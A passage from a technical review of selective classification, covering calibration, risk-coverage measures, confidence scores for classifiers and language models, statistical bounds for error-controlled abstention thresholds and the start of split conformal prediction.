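| 6, 7 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.112 | 0.09 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 70% | 0.476 | 0.242 | 0.17 |

Moving the errors from places 4 and 9 to places 6 and 7 leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged but improves AURC. The list with three errors has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the list with errors in first and last place, but a better AURC.

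### Calibration error

None of these measures uses the confidence scores as numbers, only the order they produce. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) tests whether the numbers are accurate. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

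where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

If the five most confident predictions in the example go in one bin and the other five in another, each bin contains one error and has an accuracy of 80%. Average confidence is 95% in the first bin and 75% in the second. These differ from the accuracy by 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin it is 0.05, because overconfidence at high scores partly cancels underconfidence at low scores. With ten bins of one prediction each, it is 0.28. Two published values are comparable only if the researchers used the same binning and enough data to fill the bins.

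A low ECE also does not mean that the confidence score can detect errors, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can still have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), depends on both calibration and ranking. Traub and colleagues consider this a drawback for selective classification, since better calibration alone can improve the Brier score.

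### The best attainable curve

Accuracy limits what any ranking can achieve. A classifier with accuracy a has a right answer for a fraction a of its inputs. An ideal ranking accepts all of these first, so the system makes no errors until coverage reaches a. Beyond that it has only errors left to add. The highest possible accuracy on the answered inputs at coverage c is therefore

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

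A model that is 90% accurate can reach at most 94.7% accuracy (0.90/0.95) at 95% coverage, even with a perfect confidence score. If a customer asks for 99% accuracy at that coverage, the team needs a more accurate model.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 network was 93.54% accurate. At 96.0% coverage, meaning that the least confident 4.0% of its predictions were rejected, its selective risk (the error rate on the remaining predictions) was 4.9%. An ideal ranking, which places every right answer above every wrong one, would have reduced this to 2.6%. At 89.7% coverage, the network's selective risk was 2.6%, while the ideal ranking's would have been zero.

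*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy the *selective classification gap*. In the ten-prediction example, the gap at 80% coverage is 12.5 percentage points, because the ideal system gets all eight accepted predictions right and the actual one gets seven right. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

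### Why systems fall short of the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

gap ≤ label noise + limited capacity + ranking error + sampling noise + optimisation error and shift.

- *Label noise* is present when the input does not settle the answer. Suppose every input gives the best possible model a 90% chance of being right. No score can tell in advance which tenth will go wrong, so accuracy stays at 90% at every coverage. The ideal curve demands 100% at 90% coverage, and the whole gap of 10 points is noise.
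- *Limited capacity* means that the classifier is too simple to learn the right relationship.
- *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the average probability of being right among the inputs that the system accepts with the same average among the inputs that it should have accepted at that coverage.
- *Sampling noise* comes from measuring on a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
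- *Optimisation error and shift* cover training that stopped short of the best solution and data that differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot add smaller practical losses here, such as ties between scores.

The list is a better guide to causes than an exact accounting. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the sources interact, since a larger network often improves both the classifier and its ranking. The formula for the capacity term is also doubtful. For two classes, it compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability that the answer is class 1. The two are equal whenever the model predicts class 1, so the term is zero even when that prediction is certain to be wrong.

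The experiments support the causes themselves. Rabanser and Papernot trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on photographs of 196 car models. The larger networks came closer to their ideal curves. To test label noise, the researchers used versions of the CIFAR images relabelled by people and picked out those whose labels disagreed most. Accuracy was lower across the curve for these images. In a small test with Google's Gemma 3 language models, the average gap on the multiple-choice exam MMLU was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

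Someone whose system falls short can use the list to choose a remedy. Collecting repeated labels for the same examples shows how much of the shortfall comes from noise. A larger model addresses limited capacity, and a different confidence score addresses poor ranking.

### Rescaling without reordering

Developers often recalibrate an overconfident model by passing its scores through a function φ fitted on a calibration set. If φ is strictly increasing, recalibration cannot change how the scores rank the inputs. The new score φ(c(x)) is at least φ(τ) exactly when the old score c(x) is at least the threshold τ, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors.

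Replacing every score s in the ten-prediction example with 0.8 + (s − 0.85)/10 lowers the ECE from 0.10 to 0.01. The top five scores now average 0.81 and the bottom five 0.79. The ranking does not change, so AURC, AUGRC and AUROC stay the same. The fourth prediction, which is wrong, still ranks above six others, and a system that answers the eight highest-scoring inputs answers the same eight as before, with the same error among them.

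Recalibration does matter if the threshold comes from Chow's rule, which sets it at 0.9 when the penalty for an error is ten times that for an abstention. With the original scores, the system answers five inputs and gets one wrong, for a total penalty of 15 (10 for the error and 1 for each of the five abstentions). With the recalibrated scores, it abstains on all ten, for a total of 10. Recalibration has moved the system to a point with a lower total penalty on the same risk–coverage curve.

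Some methods of recalibration make the ranking worse. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. With the two bins used above, all ten predictions would get 0.8, which reduces the ECE to zero but means the system can only choose among them at random. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser had listed a form of binning among the ways to improve a ranking, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which it consistently lowered AUROC. They also warn against vector scaling, which adjusts the scores of each class separately, for the same reason.

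### Why temperature scaling can reorder scores

*Temperature scaling* is the most widely used method of recalibration, and it is a partial exception. A classifier's final layer produces a raw score z for each class, and the *softmax* function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by a constant T first:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

Dividing by a T above 1 makes the model less confident but doesn't change the predicted class, because the classes stay in the same order for each input. The ranking of inputs by confidence can change, because the confidence in the top class depends on all the other classes, whose probabilities do not all grow at the same rate.

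Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. One input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, confidence is 0.576 for the first input and 0.512 for the second. At T = 3, the figures are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. The second input's runner-up was already almost level with the top class, so raising T increased its probability relative to the top class only slightly, whereas both lower classes in the first input gained a good deal. This cannot happen with only two classes, because confidence then depends on a single difference between raw scores.

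Such reversals require a particular pattern of raw scores, so Rabanser and Papernot expect them to have little effect. They cite conflicting earlier results. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make abstention worse, while Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve it slightly.

### Calibration and ranking in experiments

To compare the two effects, Rabanser and Papernot tested four ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network and two larger ones. Plain softmax takes the largest softmax value. Temperature scaling adjusts it afterwards. Self-adaptive training changes uncertain labels while the network is learning, and an ensemble averages five separately trained networks. Rabanser reports these results, in which "gap" is the average gap over all coverages:

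| Score | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

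On the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap, which is the excess AURC. Self-adaptive training left that network badly calibrated but with a slightly smaller gap. Plain softmax and temperature scaling use the same classifier with the same errors, so comparing them isolates the effect of the confidence score. Ensembles and self-adaptive training also change the classifier, and excess AURC falls as accuracy rises, so part of their advantage may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking.

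Rabanser and Papernot also tested ranking more directly by training a second, small network to predict from the classifier's internal features whether the classifier would make an error. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out usable information. On CIFAR-100, the test showed substantial room for improvement over plain softmax and temperature scaling, but little over self-adaptive training or ensembles. On the car photographs, only the ensemble had little room for improvement.

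Distribution shift widened the gap. On CIFAR-10C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage such as blur, fog and compression to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity, Rabanser reports that the average gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. Shift also contributed to the gap on Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that under shift, abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. We can't tell from these figures alone how much the ranking deteriorated, because damaging the images also lowers accuracy. If the scores were random throughout, so that the ranking was no worse after the shift, the excess AURC would still rise from 0.05 to 0.35 if accuracy fell from 95% to 50%. Reporting AUROC and accuracy alongside the gap would separate the two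 effects.

### How good is plain softmax?

Researchers have designed many methods for abstention, some of which add an extra output or a separate network to decide when to answer. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) found that the leading methods did better because they trained a better classifier, not because of their selection mechanisms. The team got still better results by keeping the trained classifier and using its own class scores, instead of those mechanisms, to decide when to answer.

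Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar view in *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification* (2023), a large comparison of confidence scores for image classifiers. They tested many datasets and several kinds of shift and found that plain softmax was often hard to beat. Rabanser and Papernot cite this result as their reason for including softmax in their experiments.

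Traub and colleagues later qualified the result by reusing the same benchmark, with 13 confidence scores and six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC. The three best methods changed on five of the six datasets. Rankings under each measure were stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so the changes came from the choice of measure rather than chance. A claim that one score beats another by AURC therefore needs checking against a second measure.

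Ensembles have also outperformed plain softmax, both on CIFAR-100 and on three other image datasets, where Rabanser reports that an ensemble of five networks cut the average gap by about half or more. The advantage depends on how the networks are trained. Under strict *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits what a model can reveal about any one training example, the five networks have to share one privacy allowance, which makes each less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble trained this way had a larger gap than plain softmax (0.222 against 0.205).

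In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh propose scores for shifted data that use likelihood ratios to compare how typical an input is of the model's right predictions with how typical it is of the wrong ones. In their tests on images and language, these scores consistently outperformed existing baselines.

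## Computing a confidence score for a classifier

Plain softmax ranks outputs using only the numbers that one network produces for one input. A better ranking needs more information, which can come from other networks trained on the same data, earlier versions of the same network, or the training examples. Using any of these takes extra resources, and some are unavailable to a team that did not train the model.

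### Maximum softmax probability

The largest class probability, c(x) = max_j p_j(x), takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes these probabilities. However, Rabanser notes that it is overconfident on inputs that are ambiguous, hard to classify or unrecognisable.

Part of the reason is that softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for three classes give a confidence of 0.976, and so do raw scores of −3, −7 and −8. If the second set is low because the input resembles none of the classes, the confidence score doesn't show it. Softmax also makes the probabilities of the classes add up to 1, even when the input is meaningless.

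Temperature scaling hardly changes how inputs rank by confidence, so a team that wants to catch more errors at the same coverage needs a different score.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

A *deep ensemble* consists of M networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The score is the largest probability after averaging:

c(x) = max_j (1/M) Σ_m p_j^(m)(x).

Suppose five networks classify an input as A or B. Three give A a probability of 0.9, and the other two give B a probability of 0.9. The average for A is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58. At a threshold of 0.8, any one of these networks would have answered, but the ensemble abstains. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as a single network, both for training and for each prediction. Averaging also doesn't reveal a mistake that all the networks make, which can easily happen because they learn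 from the same data.

*Dropout sampling* imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If developers leave it on after training, each run uses a slightly different network, and they can average the probabilities from many runs. The method requires only one round of training, but it often needs dozens of runs per input and works only on networks with dropout layers.

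Dropout runs may also differ too little from one another to add much. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout with separately trained networks on a task where a model identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum by choosing from a list of candidates. Averaging five separately trained networks raised the share of correct first choices from 11.8% to 13.1%, while averaging 50 dropout runs raised it only from 11.5% to 11.7%.

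### Agreement between training checkpoints

Developers commonly save copies of a network, called checkpoints, while it trains. Rabanser uses them to measure how settled each prediction was. Let a_t be 1 if checkpoint t predicts a different class from the final network, and 0 if it predicts the same one. With T checkpoints, the instability of a prediction is

s(x) = Σ_t (t/T)^k · a_t,

and the system abstains when s(x) is too high. The weight (t/T)^k makes late disagreements count for more, since nearly every prediction changes early in training. With ten checkpoints and k = 2, disagreements at the first and second add up to 0.05, while disagreements at the eighth and ninth add up to 1.45. Values of k between 1 and 3 worked best.

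Rabanser tested this score on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of food photographs. It beat plain softmax and self-adaptive training, and performed about as well as a deep ensemble. Computing the score for every member of an ensemble and averaging the scores worked better still.

The method adds almost nothing to training beyond storing the checkpoints, but each prediction requires running up to about 50 of them. It works less well when the late checkpoints are nearly identical, as can happen with very large networks or some learning-rate schedules. Because the checkpoints all come from one training run, they are mostly variations on one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different ones. If the training data changed during the run, early checkpoints reflect a different task and their disagreement means little.

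### Learning when to reject

Another approach is to train the rejection rule together with the classifier. *SelectiveNet* (2019), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a network whose shared layers feed three outputs, or "heads". The prediction head chooses a class, and the selection head produces a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The system answers only if g(x) is above 0.5. Developers fix a target coverage in advance and minimise

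α · [selective risk + λ · max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)²] + (1 − α) · auxiliary loss.

Without the coverage penalty, the network could reach a low selective risk by rejecting almost every input. The auxiliary loss comes from the third head, which is used only during training. This head classifies every training example, including those the selection head rejects, so that the shared layers learn useful features from all of them.

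SelectiveNet needs no extra runs per input, but developers cannot add it to a model that is already trained. It is trained for one coverage level, so a team that later wants a different level may have to train it again.

Self-adaptive training adds an "abstain" class instead. During training it keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each example. If this average gives the example's label a probability of 0.3, the loss pushes the network towards that label with a weight of 0.3 and towards "abstain" with a weight of 0.7.

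Feng and colleagues attributed the success of such methods to better classifiers. Self-adaptive training, for example, may produce a better classifier because it reduces the influence of mislabeled examples on the network. When the team replaced the learned rejection rule with the ordinary class scores, results improved at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. Adding a training term that encourages confident predictions improved the results further.

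A later comparison of 18 methods, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), gives some support to this finding. The table shows error rates on one of its datasets at a target coverage of 90%, each with a margin of about 0.5 percentage points.

| Training method | Learned rejection | Softmax as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | – | 6.4% |
| Self-adaptive training | 7.3% | 6.7% |
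| Self-adaptive training with the confidence term | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| SelectiveNet | 7.1% | 6.8% |
| SelectiveNet with the confidence term | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Softmax did better in three of the four pairs, but the differences were within the margins of error. The special training didn't help here either, since the ordinary classifier had the lowest error rate in the table. An ensemble whose predictions were ranked by averaged softmax reached 6.3%.

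### Auditing a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it. It may still be able to check each prediction against labelled cases, and two principles guide most methods for doing so:

- The *density principle*: a prediction is reliable only if the training data contain similar cases.
- The *local fit principle*: a prediction is reliable only if the model was right on those similar cases.

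Suppose a model predicts that a 19-year-old in intensive care will survive. If the training data include hundreds of similar patients but the model was wrong about a third of them, the prediction satisfies the density principle but fails on local fit. If there are only two similar patients and the model was right about both, local fit looks perfect but is based on almost no evidence.

*Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Abu-Hanna and Bellazzi, 2022) combined the two checks and applied them to simulated data and to predictions of death in hospital among real intensive care patients. The paper was concerned with patients from a different population than the training data and patients from groups that the data under-represent.

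Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *RelAI*, turned the same idea into a software tool that works with any type of model. The tool checks density with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network learns to do this for the kinds of case it trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar patient. The tool checks local fit with a second model that encodes how well the classifier performs in different regions of the data. RelAI identified unreliable predictions better than alternative methods on synthetic data. In a study of outcomes for patients with multiple sclerosis, the predictions it rated reliable were more accurate than the rest.

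A useful score should achieve at least that, but the classifier's own confidence often does too. A harder test is to compare the two at the same coverage. The ratings in the multiple sclerosis study were also associated with patients' sex, place of residence and eye symptoms, so a clinic that withheld every prediction rated unreliable would withhold more from some groups of patients than from others.

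### Resampling uncertainty estimation

Both principles depend on what counts as similar. The plain distance between two patients' records can mislead, because the model may treat very different records the same way. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) avoids choosing a distance measure by estimating how much a prediction would change if the model had been trained on slightly different data.

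The direct way to find out is the *bootstrap*. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original at random, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all, trains a new model on it, and repeats this many times. *Resampling uncertainty estimation* (RUE) replaces the retraining with an approximation:

θ\* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀).

Here θ̂ is the trained model's parameters, and θ\* is an estimate of what they would have been after retraining on a new dataset. Each column of L is the gradient of the loss on one training example, which describes how that loss changes with the parameters. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves. The vector w records how often each example appears in the new dataset, and w₀ is a vector of ones. RUE draws many versions of w, computes the prediction for each resulting θ\*, and uses the standard deviation of these predictions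 as its uncertainty score.

A very small model shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model predicts one number for everyone, and the training values are 1, 2 and 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the mean, 3. The gradients at 3 are 2, 1 and −3, and H is 3. A resample that drops the 1 and counts the 6 twice has w − w₀ = (−1, 0, 1), so the formula gives

3 − (−2 − 3)/3 = 4.67.

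The mean of 2, 6 and 6 is also 4.67. The formula is exact here because the loss has the same curvature everywhere. For a neural network, it is only an approximation.

Schulam and Saria show that with many training examples the squared score is close to

Σ_i r_i² · k(x, x_i),

where r_i is the model's error on training example i and k measures how similar that example is to x from the model's point of view. Large errors on similar examples raise the score, which is the local fit principle. The density principle enters through k, which is smaller when the training data strongly determine the parameters that matter for x.

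They tested RUE on eight datasets with models that predict numbers, such as house prices or the strength of concrete. On most of the datasets, RUE was better at finding large errors than three other methods for already trained models. But on data from a power plant, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, barely better than chance. On all eight datasets, RUE assigned lower probabilities to the true values than deep ensembles did, although the ensemble figures came from an earlier publication.

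The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a network with ten million parameters it would have 100 trillion entries. The networks in these tests had a single hidden layer of 50 units. Schulam and Saria list approximations that avoid storing the full matrix but leave testing them to later work.

### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use distances directly and need nothing from the classifier except the class it predicts. Their *trust score* is

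trust score = (distance from x to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance from x to the predicted class).

A value above 1 means x is closer to the predicted class than to any other. Before measuring distances, the method removes the fraction α of each class's examples that lie in the sparsest regions, because they may be outliers or labelling errors.

Suppose class A has training examples at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and class B has examples at (5, 5), (6, 5), (5, 6) and (6, 6), plus a stray one at (2, 1.5). A new input lies at (2, 1).

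- Its nearest example of class A is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.
- Once the stray example is gone, its nearest example of class B is (5, 5), at a distance of 5.
- If the classifier predicts A, the trust score is 5/1 = 5. If it predicts B, the score is 1/5 = 0.2.

If the stray example had stayed in the data, the distance to B would have been 0.5, and the score for a prediction of A would have been 0.5 instead of 5.

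The ratio alone doesn't test density. An input at (−3, −3) is more than four units away from every training example, yet a prediction of A gets a trust score of 2.67. Nicora and colleagues' framework would separately check the density around such an input.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. But both classifiers can be wrong, so a high score gives little assurance that a prediction is correct where even the best possible classifier often errs.

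On five small datasets, with three types of classifier, the trust score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score gave little or no improvement, even when the team measured distances between the network's internal features instead of pixels. They describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

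### Results on mass spectra

Jürgens and colleagues' study is a useful test of these scores because identifying molecules from mass spectra is difficult and errors matter. Hospitals use mass spectra to diagnose metabolic disorders, and regulators use them to identify pollutants. The model first predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the molecule contains a particular substructure. It then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how closely they match the fingerprint. The test set had 17,556 spectra.

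The next table shows how well different scores ranked the first choices of an ensemble of five networks. Its values are AURC, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Score | Rescaled AURC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged candidate probabilities | 0.347 |
| Largest candidate probability | 0.366 |
| Disagreement between networks (epistemic uncertainty) | 0.438 |
| Gap between the two best matches | 0.439 |
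| Number of candidates | 0.548 |
| Total uncertainty about the fingerprint | 0.917 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.985 |

The largest probability, equivalent to plain softmax, came close to the best score. With a stronger network it came first, at 0.356 against 0.365 for entropy. Entropy was clearly better on an easier version of the task, in which the correct molecule only had to be among the top 20 candidates (with the first network, 0.359 against 0.498). Entropy takes the whole list of candidates into account, while the largest probability concerns only the top candidate.

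Uncertainty about the fingerprint was almost useless, because a model can predict a fingerprint confidently and still be unable to choose between two candidates that both fit it. A team should therefore score confidence in the decision users will act on, not in an intermediate step.

Distance to the training data was no better than guessing, and counting the candidates worked much better. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the network's internal features help it to match molecules and need not reflect how hard a spectrum is. The benchmark may also contribute, because it keeps the test molecules structurally different from the training molecules. Most test spectra are therefore somewhat unfamiliar and differ less in their distance from the training data. Distance could still be useful where only a few inputs are unusual.

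### Scoring a closed model from outside

Some commercial models return an answer without any probabilities. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) compute a confidence score for such models when they classify or describe images. They use a separate, smaller model such as CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors and places a picture close to a fitting caption. The simplest score is the similarity between the image's vector and the answer's vector, but it works rather poorly because typical similarities vary from one class to another.

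Their method adds a stored collection of images with captions. It finds the stored images most similar to the new one, averages the vectors of their captions, and compares the answer with this average. It then checks how much better the answer fits than alternative texts. This outperformed the simple score and other baselines on captioning, matching images to texts, and distinguishing similar classes. The method needs no training, and a general collection of images is enough, although one from the same field usually works better.

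### Choosing a score

Access to the model rules out many options before cost becomes an issue.

| What the team has | Possible scores | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes and labelled examples | Trust score | A search through the examples for each input |
| Answers about images and a captioned collection | External scorer | A smaller model and a search for each input |
| Class probabilities | Largest probability, entropy | Almost none |
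| The trained network | Dropout sampling, RUE | Dozens of runs per input, or work with a very large matrix |
| Saved checkpoints | Checkpoint disagreement | Up to about 50 runs per input |
| The means to train again | Deep ensemble, learned rejection | Several trainings and runs per input, or one training per target coverage |

A team with class probabilities should start with the largest one and adopt another score only if it does better on held-out data. If the team can train several networks, an ensemble is the best-supported next step, and it often raises accuracy as well. If the budget covers only one training run but predictions can take longer, checkpoints saved during that run are a good substitute. Learned rejection is harder to justify, given Feng and colleagues' results. The trust score is worth trying on tables with a modest number of columns, but much less so on images.

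The number of errors among the labelled examples largely determines how well a team can make this comparison. If a classifier is 95% accurate, 500 labelled examples contain about 25 errors. An AUROC of 0.85 measured on so few errors has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so another confidence score with an AUROC of 0.82 could easily be better. Testing both scores on the same examples removes some of the noise. Having so few errors is a bigger problem for a team that wants to train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes, because the model would have only 25 examples of mistakes to learn from.

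## Setting a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit

Suppose a hospital decides that at most 1% of its system's answers may be wrong. It picks a threshold, and the system then answers 300 cases in the calibration set without an error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system with a true error rate of 0.9% would do the same about 7% of the time.

The exact 95% upper bound is the error rate b at which a clean run of 300 would have a probability of only 5%:

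(1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b ≈ 0.0099.

So 300 cases without an error only just support a limit of 1%. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000.

When the system makes k errors on n accepted cases, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n and δ is the accepted risk that the bound turns out too low. This is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. The simpler *Hoeffding bound* adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. It is easier to compute but much looser when errors are rare. For 300 cases and δ = 0.05 it adds 7.1 percentage points, even if there were no errors at all.

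### Trying many thresholds

A 95% upper bound on the error rate has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The risk grows if a team computes a bound for each of 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient result. If the 20 bounds were independent, the probability that at least one was too low could reach 64%. The accepted cases overlap from one threshold to the next, so the actual probability is lower by an unknown amount.

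The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05 and 20 thresholds, each bound uses 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance that any bound is too low is at most 5%, however much the cases overlap.

| Errors among 300 accepted cases | Observed error rate | Exact bound, one threshold | Exact bound, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
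| 6 | 2% | 3.9% | 5.5% |

With a limit of 5%, six errors would be acceptable if the team had fixed one threshold in advance, but not if it had tried 20. Likewise, a team that compares several confidence scores on its calibration set should either count every combination of score and threshold or choose the score on other data.

### The Geifman–El-Yaniv algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches for a good threshold instead of trying every one. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m calibration examples, an error limit r\* and a value for δ.

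1. Sort the examples by confidence and take the score of the middle one as the threshold.
2. Count the errors among the examples at or above the threshold.
3. Compute the exact upper bound, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. If the bound is below r\*, move to the middle of the lower-scoring half, so that the system answers more inputs. Otherwise move to the middle of the higher-scoring half.
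5. Keep halving the range in this way for ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, then return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 rounds. The user needs to check the returned bound because it can be well above r\* if the score ranks the outputs badly.

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv report a guaranteed error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, with δ = 0.001. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the five classes the network ranked most likely. The error rate on separate test images was 1.9%, and it also stayed below the stated bound in all their other runs.

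However, the published bounds do not match what the formula gives for the published counts. In the strictest CIFAR-10 run, the network accepted about 3,911 of 5,000 calibration images and misclassified about 31 of those. The formula gives a bound of 1.5% for these counts, but the paper lists 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, the formula gives about 2.3% instead of the reported 2%. Applied as described, the algorithm would have chosen stricter thresholds and accepted fewer images.

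The correction is also slightly too small. It accounts for the 13 thresholds the search tries, but which ones it tries depends on the errors already counted. A strict correction would account for every threshold the search could have reached, up to 5,000, which would raise the CIFAR-10 bound from 1.5% to 1.8%. Choosing a short list of thresholds in advance avoids the problem.

Jürgens and colleagues applied the algorithm to their mass spectra, using half of the test set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. The observed error rate was below the limit at every setting they tried. The share of spectra the system could answer depended strongly on the difficulty of the task and the chosen limit. It reached 87% when the correct molecule only had to be among the top 20 candidates and half the answers were allowed to be wrong. When the first candidate had to be correct, the system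 had to abstain on most spectra, because its first candidate was correct for only 13% of them.

### A version for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same reasoning to question answering. The method starts with K thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results. It computes an upper bound on the error rate for each threshold, using δ/K. Among the thresholds whose bound is under the limit, it picks the one that lets the model answer the most questions. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

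They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, scoring confidence by *semantic entropy*, which is low when ten sampled answers to a question mean the same thing. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives results with the exact bound for five of the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Coverage and error rates are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold.

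| Model | Error rate at full coverage | 5% limit: splits without a threshold | 5% limit: coverage | 5% limit: error rate | 10% limit: coverage | 10% limit: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 29.9% | 5.7% | 56.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 23.8% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39.0% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 9.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0 | 71.6% | 4.2% | 93.7% | 9.0% |
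| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62.1% | 4.0% | 99.9% | 8.8% |

At the 5% limit, LLaMA-3.1-8B answered more questions than Qwen2.5-14B even though it made more errors overall, so its scores must have separated right answers from wrong ones better. The choice of bound strongly affected whether a threshold could be found. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models had none for the 5% limit in any split.

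For Vicuna-7B, the method found a threshold in only one split, and the error rate there exceeded the limit. For Vicuna-13B on a multiple-choice test, it found thresholds in 14 splits, where the error rate averaged 5.5%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which counts a split without a threshold as a success. But a method that rarely finds a threshold tends to find one in calibration halves that happen to contain few errors. A team that meets a limit only after several tries should therefore be suspicious of the result.

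The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because Dong and Shinnou scanned every score in the calibration set and used δ without dividing it by K. They justify this with *fixed-sequence testing*, which tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after failures. The method worked reasonably well on these data, but the results don't establish that the stated confidence level holds.

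The limit also applies only to what the labels count as an error. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its similarity score against the reference answer reached 0.6, so a wrong answer with similar wording could pass.

### Split conformal prediction

When two diagnoses are plausible, a system could return both instead of abstaining. *Split conformal prediction* returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes how to apply it to any trained model.

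Suppose a team has 99 calibration examples and accepts that 10% of sets will miss the right answer. For each example it computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. It sorts the scores and takes as its cut-off the one in place

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90,

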